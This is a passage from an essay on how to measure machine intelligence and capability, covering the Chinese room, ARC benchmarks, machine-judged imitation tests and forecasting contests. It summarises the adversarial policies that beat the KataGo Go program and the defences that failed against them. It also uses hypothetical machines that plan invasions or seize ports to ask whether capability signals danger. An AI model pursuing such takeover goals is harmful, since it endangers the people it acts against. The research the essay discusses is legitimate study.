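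Passing an imitation test could still be a good guide to danger, since Block's machine, a lookup table of conversations, will never be built. If there are a thousand sensible remarks at each point, a conversation of only 30 remarks can go in 10^90 ways, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that such a table is finite, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Yudkowsky's proposal to divide an agent's results by the resources it used would give the table a score close to zero.

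The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to this kind of point in a comment on Daily Nous. He considers the size of the table irrelevant, because the example is meant to show only that good output and intelligence are different things. This fairly defends Block's argument about the concept of intelligence. But someone questioning an actual machine wants to know what is probably going on inside it, and can rule out a complete table because nobody could have built one.

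A machine could still rely on a smaller store of memorized answers, like a program that looks up sums in a table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts retrieving answers with processing questions flexibly and efficiently. Testing models on unfamiliar tasks is one way to tell the two apart.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had published a similar thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out characters that Chinese speakers read as excellent answers. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, since it has nothing that the man lacks. Some critics answered that the man is only one part of the system and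 that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Block noticed the resemblance between his example and Searle's but, according to *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), disagreed with Searle's conclusions. Searle's argument applies to any program, whereas Block's is about one very crude way of producing answers and leaves open whether a program that worked differently could be intelligent.

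*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) stresses that Searle's Chinese room argument is about genuine understanding, not how well a machine performs its task. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If the people outside are rice merchants and the rulebook produces good bargaining, they will pay as much as they would to a human negotiator, even though the man inside has no idea that he is selling rice and may want only his lunch.

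So a lack of understanding would not make Searle's room less able to achieve a goal, provided that its rules contain one. If the room ruined the merchants, an investigator could judge its competence by checking whether the rules aimed at a high price, and the man's ignorance would be irrelevant. Understanding may matter a great deal to whether anyone in the room deserves blame. It would matter to competence only if a machine without it behaved worse in some situation, and Searle stipulates that it would not. Whether real machines without understanding behave worse is an open question that people can investigate.

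### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing experiments) returned to the old arguments in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and concluded that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). As Daily Nous quotes them, we infer other people's intelligence from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", not by looking inside their heads, and the four academics want to judge machines the same way. They consider no single test decisive, but argue that the evidence builds up until general intelligence is the best explanation for it.

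Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and problem solving at doctoral level in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that asking for the third would demand more of machines than of people. They also did not require machines to have perfect accuracy or a body.

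They also denied that intelligence requires autonomy. They compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as answering accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle could contribute to a disaster without aiming at one. In the Greek story, the Oracle told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Since the answer was accurate, his ruin is better evidence about his judgement than about the Oracle's.

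Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, object that high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are not the same as flexibility. Developers sometimes train models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar questions. These models do well on the test but worse in real settings that differ only slightly from it. They also mention a 1960s experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in new pictures, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

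The most useful example compares how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. A test that recorded only the verdicts would not detect this difference. In a hospital, such overconfidence could lead a model to recommend a dangerous treatment when it should have asked for another scan, and the resulting harm would be a sign of incompetence.

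Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which includes the phrase "wide range of environments". The phrase supports their complaint that benchmarks cover too few situations. The definition doesn't support their claim that people should look at the mechanism behind the behaviour, because a model that could handle enough unfamiliar situations would satisfy it regardless of mechanism. They also criticise current models for lacking persistent goals, but Legg and Hutter supply the goal from outside.

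Some of their evidence is already out of date. They played down reports that AI had solved open problems in mathematics, partly because some of the problems were obscure. AI has since settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Those results don't show that a model knows when to doubt a news source, but they make it harder to argue that models succeed mostly on familiar questions.

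*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, disputes the comparison between machines and people. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes whose contents are unknown, but Vannacci argues that this is true only of the human mind. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that principle is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence, so establishing general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

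Vannacci's standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of brain cells, it would seem to leave no room for human intelligence either. Knowing the principle a machine works on also leaves a lot unexplained. A spectator who knows that a chess program chooses its moves by arithmetic still doesn't know why it has just given up a bishop, but "it has seen a forced win" might explain it. According to Johnson, Leon Bergen says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

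Maudlin's comment makes better use of the same difference. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether something in a grocery store is real fruit. A glance is normally enough, but it should count for less if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Similarly, he thinks that knowing engineers built a machine to produce human-sounding text should make us less confident that intelligence produced it.

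How much lower depends on what the observer is trying to find out. A wax apple fails as soon as somebody bites it. If a machine produces a plan for seizing a port and the plan works, the machine may still lack whatever Maudlin means by intelligence, but its plan has passed a comparable practical test against the port's defenders.

### Machines that judge machines

In all these tests, people decide how human a machine seems. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposes a test without people. To compare two systems, A and B, the experimenter tells one copy of B that it will talk either to another copy of B or to A pretending to be B, with equal odds. If B's guesses about which it is talking to are not noticeably better than chance, A ranks at least as high as B. The reasoning is that A can do everything B can do, as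 far as B can tell. If B can't pass as A when the roles are reversed, A ranks strictly higher.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tried this on nine language models in 2,160 trials. Each model's score was the average of its success at fooling the others and at catching them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, and the small model Ministral 8B came last with 0.45. The ranking was close to that of the usual benchmarks, although the experimenters had supplied no test questions. A model good at one skill wasn't always good at the other. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges 91% of the time but was right only 55% of the time as a judge.

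The agreement with benchmarks is encouraging but not very surprising. The nine models ranged from small ones to some of the best then available, and many tests would have separated them. The models also relied heavily on style. In the trials where Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify the questions, 88.5% included at least one question about identity, manner or similar signs, and 62.6% included one about a subject such as mathematics, logic or science. Still, most of the results they checked stayed the same when they told the judges to ignore style.

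Block's complaint about gullible judges applies to machine judges too. When Ministral was the judge, Gemini fooled it almost every time, however long they talked. Claude Opus 4.6 detected Gemini in 40% of trials when the judge could send only one message, and in 90% when it could send three or more. A pass depends on the judge's skill and the length of the conversation. The ranking also isn't always consistent. Under the strictest standard, when A could pass as B and B could pass as C, A could pass as C just under 60% of the time.

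A system may fail an imitation test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a judge that asks for a password stored in every copy of itself. Even a vastly more capable system would fail if nobody had told it the password. If the definition covered people, it might also already rank GPT-4.5 above them, because GPT-4.5 can pass as a person in a five-minute chat, while a person trying to pass as GPT-4.5 would probably fail if the judge asked for the same paragraph in Finnish, Tamil and Welsh. A short, casual chat seems to be weak evidence for that ranking.

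Mitropolsky sees a major advantage in this game over ordinary benchmarks, whose questions and answers end up in the training data of later models once the test is well known. Here the judges make up their own questions, and models that had read about the game might only get better at asking them. But a model can't imitate a system it has never encountered, so in another version the imitator could question a copy of its target before the game began. Gemini's imitation of Claude then went from easy to detect to almost undetectable, and in a smaller experiment a single question was enough. Other models did worse after practising, apparently because they copied and exaggerated a few of the target's quirks.

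## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

Most tests record how well a system performs but not how much practice it needed, so they would not show the difference between Gemini and the models that got worse at imitation with practice. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the skill such tests measure should not be mistaken for intelligence.

### How developers buy skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began by observing that people infer one another's intelligence from their skills. Someone who plays chess very well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess, and she must have learned it with abilities that would help her learn other things. The inference fails for a chess program, which may be unable to learn anything.

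Chollet describes two ways to make a machine more skilled at a task without making it better at handling unfamiliar situations. Developers can build in their own knowledge of the task, or they can supply enormous amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with the right move for each. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and could play only a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

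Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficient learning, or "skill-acquisition efficiency", and treats skill as a product of intelligence. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof.

He accepts that it is right to measure skill at a task if nobody needs the machine to do anything else. This exception covers some dangerous machines. A burglar's robot that practised on ten million locks may open a front door as easily as one that practised on ten. The homeowner would notice the difference only after fitting a new kind of lock. Efficient learning matters most when people resist the machine, because they keep changing the task.

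### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's score:

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over a chosen range of tasks. He expresses each term in the fraction as a share of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors, or built-in knowledge, are the share that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information in its training examples, added up example by example. Generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing after combining the system's starting state with the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

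Chollet illustrates the difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero". Then comes a point at −0.1, which is also "true", and the rule fails. A longer program that remembers the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule had worked, the difficulty would have been zero, and the system would have earned nothing for its success. (Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, rewards agents for preferring simple explanations.)

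Suppose two systems both score 1 on a task of difficulty 0.4, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000, and each starts with 0.2 of the solution. Each example offers the fast system another 0.04, so its experience is 0.4 and the task adds 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The slow system sees the same ten examples a thousand times each, but absorbs so little that an average showing still offers it 0.02 of the solution. Its experience is therefore 200, and the task adds 0.4 / 200.2, or about 0.002. The fast system gets over 300 times as much credit for the same skill.

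Experience depends on how much new information a system receives, not on the number of examples. If the fast system had continued through all 10,000 showings after learning everything from the first ten, its experience would still be 0.4, because the rest would have added nothing new. A system would score zero if a developer had written the whole solution into it beforehand, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

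These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones. Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which depend on the programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can even approximate these lengths, and that the choice of language can change the difficulty enormously. If the missing part is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes both a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Gurevich finds the formal version unconvincing but thinks it can serve as inspiration. He likes the idea behind it, though he doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently.

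Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do, rather than on a single scale for all possible minds, as Legg and Hutter want. He regards human intelligence as specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

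### What an ARC task asks

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid and rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after", including its size and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes an answer incorrect, although the original rules allowed three attempts.

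The puzzles contain no words or arrows. They require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have at birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count to about ten, and what symmetry is. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organizers keep some puzzles secret so that developers can't program in the answers.

This design limits the experience a system can get during the test, but it can't limit what the system learned beforehand. A language model is trained on far more text than any child has read. Chollet also warned that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

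ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format, but ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces it with simple turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that nobody tells the player the rules or the objective, so the player has to try actions, see what happens and work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. That brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, since the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

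### From 3% to 95.8%

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3%. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by that December, at $2.20 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq had reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle, by building extra software around another model. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The table shows some of the steps for models from the large companies. The adapted setup gives a model more help remembering its own reasoning.

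| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Leading models at launch of ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | – | under 1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 79% | – |
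| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5.2, 81.2%, from results the foundation released on December 4.

Smaller systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a public contest on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using a freely available model, four graphics processors and no internet access.

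The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to measure how efficiently people learn the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people, even when the machines won. Measured by number of actions, a machine now learns unfamiliar games faster than the typical person who finishes them.

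Astra doesn't learn the games more cheaply than people do. Its run cost about $17,000, while the human players received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula leaves out money, energy and computing time, although he suggests that other definitions could include them.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in one setup and 100% in the other on the same test. In July, OpenAI had noticed that the setup also affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized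 old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's reply that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. The foundation also thinks a machine with truly general intelligence should be able to win with only the notes it chooses to keep. It now reports both kinds of score.

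To win in the standard setup, a model must work out the game and also decide what to write down, because it will later remember nothing else. The adapted setup mostly tests whether it can work out the game. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted setup, however much reasoning the testers allowed, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup. This suggests that its main obstacle in the standard setup was memory rather than an inability to work out the games.

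The adapted score is usually a better guide to how dangerous a model could be, because OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its products. In July, Sol's official score was 7.8%, although it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

The setup can also mislead people who study how a model fails. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, then had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the result as three patterns of error across 160 runs. When OpenAI later looked through Sol's games, it first thought the model "didn't appear too bright", then traced much of the confusion to the setup. Some of the errors that ARC Prize found may have had the same cause, which the recorded reasoning might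 not reveal.

Besides removing obstacles, extra software can add to what a model can do. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and he credits the high scores to many such design choices together. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, which the human players couldn't do. Scores like these measure the model and its tools together. Chollet would count whatever the engineers built in as priors, so the engineers deserve part of the credit.

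### What a perfect score leaves open

Chollet predicted in 2019 that a machine that matched people at ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and admitted that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

The evidence so far is mixed. AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, which is much harder than any grid puzzle. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called success on ARC impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize agrees that such success is no proof. Its games have fixed rules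 and definite endings, unlike most jobs.

The foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* openly describes its target as the remaining gap between machines and people, so a changing standard is part of the design, though critics might complain about it. If the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, leading models will do badly on each new version at its release, even if they outperform people at almost everything else. A low score then shows that a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are.

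### IQ scores for machines

Machines can do well on IQ tests too easily. Psychologists assume that the people they test have not practised the questions, but developers can study the questions, work out a method and write it into a program. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. In such cases, he says, the developers are the ones solving the problems.

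But even if a machine had never seen the questions, its score would not mean the same thing as a person's. Psychologists use the puzzles because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test is evidence about many abilities that it leaves out. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. Someone who runs 100 metres quickly is probably also better than average at swimming. A motorcycle can cover the distance faster, but it can't swim.

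In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the same point about language models, which can already score above the human average on IQ tests. They argue that success on the puzzles correlates, at best, with one kind of mental ability in one species.

Machines might have their own correlations between abilities. Language models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others, perhaps because their makers build and train them in similar ways. That would justify using a puzzle score to compare two such models, but not assuming that a model with an IQ of 130 has the other abilities that a person with that IQ probably has, such as being able to pack a suitcase.

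### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they think reducing intelligence to a single number requires arbitrary choices, since equally plausible formulas could give the same system completely different scores. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles our own and "strange" if it has an unexpected pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They think AI will probably stay strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and, sometimes in the same areas, mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

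A single bizarre failure or excellent score therefore can't show whether a system has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see, although some critics have concluded from such errors that the programs never learned what the labels mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without making anyone doubt human intelligence.

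This defence answers doubts about the program's general intelligence, but not about its reliability at the task. Suppose an invisible change to a scan makes a program overlook a tumour. The program has failed at reading scans, and the hospital should worry about that however consistent the program's method is. If every failure counted only as strangeness, nothing could show that a machine lacked general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by saying only that such errors prove little "on their own". Failures across many goals and environments would be good evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

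Strange intelligence gives the owner of Armstrong's paperclip factory a second reason to fear the machine more than the foreman. If a person misunderstood the instruction, such a stupid mistake would suggest poor judgement elsewhere. But a machine that really did misunderstand it could be hopeless at interpreting casual remarks and still be superb at planning invasions. The owner would be wrong to relax, because the harm would come from that combination.

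Armstrong's test of having no domains of stupidity is much stricter. A machine fails if it is reliably foolish in even one area. People would fail too, because they are fooled by optical illusions and have trouble finding the longest route.

The test is too strict for deciding whether a machine has general intelligence, but it is more useful for judging whether people could still beat the machine. People may need only one weakness, and strong Go programs have had some, but the weakness must matter to the contest and people must find it in time. Being unable to count the letters in a word, for example, would not make an invading machine easier to stop. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, machines may become far better than people at most things and still keep a few domains of stupidity, so anyone who waited for a machine to pass Armstrong's test before worrying about it might wait too long.

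### What it means for a model to try

The gap between Astra's two scores illustrates the difference between performance and competence. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it puts both sides under the same constraints. The standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 treats all the models alike, so it may be fair between machines. It is less fair between machines and people, because it discards the models' plans after every move, while the human players could remember theirs.

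Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of overlooking such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". They use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of refusing to count an ability as real because the machine's method is not a human one. A critic who dismissed the picture-labelling programs merely for using features that people can't see would be making the second mistake.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose a definition of capability for particular tasks. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed if it tried. This excludes lucky guesses but allows for cases where the ability is there and the effort isn't, as when a bored girl hands in a blank booklet of puzzles she could have solved.

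In a modest sense that doesn't require effort or desire, a model is trying to do a task if its instructions or training direct its behaviour towards success at that task. A model trained only to continue text might respond to "12 + 35 =" with a list of other sums, because the line looks like part of a worksheet. Before concluding that it can't add, the tester should get it to try, for example by showing it a few sums with their answers.

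The result depends on which task the tester has in mind. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 was told to pass as human even without the persona instruction. Its poor results in that condition count against its ability to choose a persona, but not its ability to write in one it is given.

Instructions don't always bring out a model's ability, and when they fail, testers may train the model on examples of the task. But training can also create the ability. Chollet's distinction between skill and the information used to acquire it helps interpret the result. If a model goes from failing at a difficult task to excelling at it after ten examples, it either had most of the skill already or learns very fast, and a cautious tester should consider both possibilities. If it needs ten million examples, the training probably supplied the skill.

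The same approach works for the machine that let its warehouse stock rot. An inspector could give a copy of it a simulated warehouse, tell it plainly to keep the food fresh, and make sure it had working thermometers and could remember what it had ordered. If the copy kept failing, the original probably failed through incompetence. If the copy succeeded every time, the inspector should look for another cause of the original failure, such as a broken sensor, a setup that erased the machine's memory, or a goal unrelated to fresh food.

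## Contests against human opponents

Nobody in the inspector's simulated warehouse is trying to make the food rot. Human opponents would look for a machine's weak points and switch methods whenever one failed. A contest seems the natural way to test how the machine would cope, but the result depends on both sides. Sometimes a win mostly shows a flaw in the loser, as when a very weak Go program beat a superhuman one.

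### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

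The winner was an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the adversary learned by playing against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started out playing at random, its makers first matched it against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

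The first adversary used a trick that depended on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner, left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and lured KataGo into passing too soon. Club players would normally agree that the scattered stones were as good as captured and remove them before counting. Under the rules for computer Go, the stones stayed, and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. KataGo had trained under those rules, so passing early was a mistake even in the game it had trained to play. But the trick worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and Wang and colleagues could block it by forbidding early passes.

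A second adversary, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a better trick. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned it and consistently beat several of these programs without help from a computer.

These losses are good evidence of incompetence. KataGo's goal was to win, it had the whole board as input, and losing the ring served no other goal. Even when Wang and colleagues let it search ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games, so the losses weren't merely due to too little search. But KataGo is incompetent only in a small part of Go, and remains far better than any professional in the rest.

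### Three results that no rating can fit

Chess and Go players often use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If the stronger player wins a share *p* of the games, the gap is:

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Two players who each win half their games against each other have equal ratings. A player who wins 97% of her games against an opponent wins about 32 for every one she loses, which gives a rating gap of about 604 points.

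Suppose KataGo is rated 4,000, an arbitrary number since only the gaps between ratings matter. The adversary should then be rated 4,604. But Wang and colleagues found that the adversary loses to most amateurs, so an amateur who usually beats it should be rated above 4,604. By these ratings, she should beat KataGo more than 97% of the time. In fact, she would have almost no chance, because KataGo beats professionals.

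No set of ratings could fit these results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateur, and the amateur above the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. This loop included a superhuman player, although some researchers had argued that real games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players improve.

Wang and colleagues interpreted the adversary's victory over KataGo in light of its losses to amateurs. If it had beaten the amateurs too, it might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. Since it lost to them, it must have been exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Investigators could run the same check on a machine that has defeated people. If a trading program ruins one bank but loses money against everyone else, its success probably comes more from a fault at that bank than from skill at trading.

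Legg and Hutter's formula could still give each Go program a score, because the score isn't meant to predict who beats whom. KataGo would presumably score higher than the adversary, even though the adversary usually beats it.

### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developer responded by having it practise ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* After the practice, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and it won 92% of games.

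In the second defence, an adversary learned to beat KataGo, then KataGo learned to beat the adversary, and so on for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had practised on, but it was still vulnerable to new ones. The table shows five adversaries' results against the first two defences. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

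| Version of KataGo | Adversary's method | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, after practising ring positions | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, after practising ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more practice | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring | 512 | 81% |
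| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program with a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, since an opponent rarely exposes blind spots that it shares.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched further ahead. But it seems to have learned to defend against particular rings rather than rings in general. The different rings look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a simple explanation. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, the novice does better than KataGo here, though she would lose almost every ordinary game to it.

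This may encourage people who expect to face a superhuman machine, although the Go researchers had some large advantages. They could play against a frozen copy of their opponent as often as they liked, and losing did them no harm. The countries next to Armstrong's paperclip factory might have no copy of the machine to practise against, and might not survive their first defeat.

### Forecasting side by side

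The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and machines predict events in the news. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot called laertes led on August 20 with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters the contest, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

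In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who studied Legg and Hutter's formula) explains that forecasters have to be compared with one another. Even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. But one season's winner may owe a lot to luck, since a few bold forecasts that happen to be right can earn many points.

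*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative number in the table means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
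| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the latest one about 94% of the time. A small real advantage could still go unnoticed, because scores vary so much from question to question. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

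The results of a third comparison, ForecastBench, are disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Good Judgment, which disputes this in *Not So Fast*, sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but it makes a reasonable point about method. It describes superforecasters who barely changed their predictions about the US Federal Reserve when others overreacted to the news, and who turned out to be right. An AI that relied on market prices would have moved with the market. Good Judgment also says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. Its other evidence, that professionals beat bots on Metaculus "by a large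 margin", no longer fits Wilson's figures for 2026.

In all these contests, the competitors answer the same questions and can't interfere with one another. One question in the spring contest asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first three months of the year, and Tesla's customers weren't trying to make anyone's prediction wrong. Beating professionals shows great skill at predicting events, which would be useful to a machine planning an invasion. But an opposing army that learned what the machine expected would try to do something else.

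Planning also requires conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions, and asks how far this success carries over to other kinds, including conditional questions such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Armstrong's machine would need to make many conditional forecasts, such as how the neighbours would respond if it took the mines first or the railways first. These are harder to check, because the machine can carry out only one plan, and nobody finds out what would have happened under the others.

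### Persuading people

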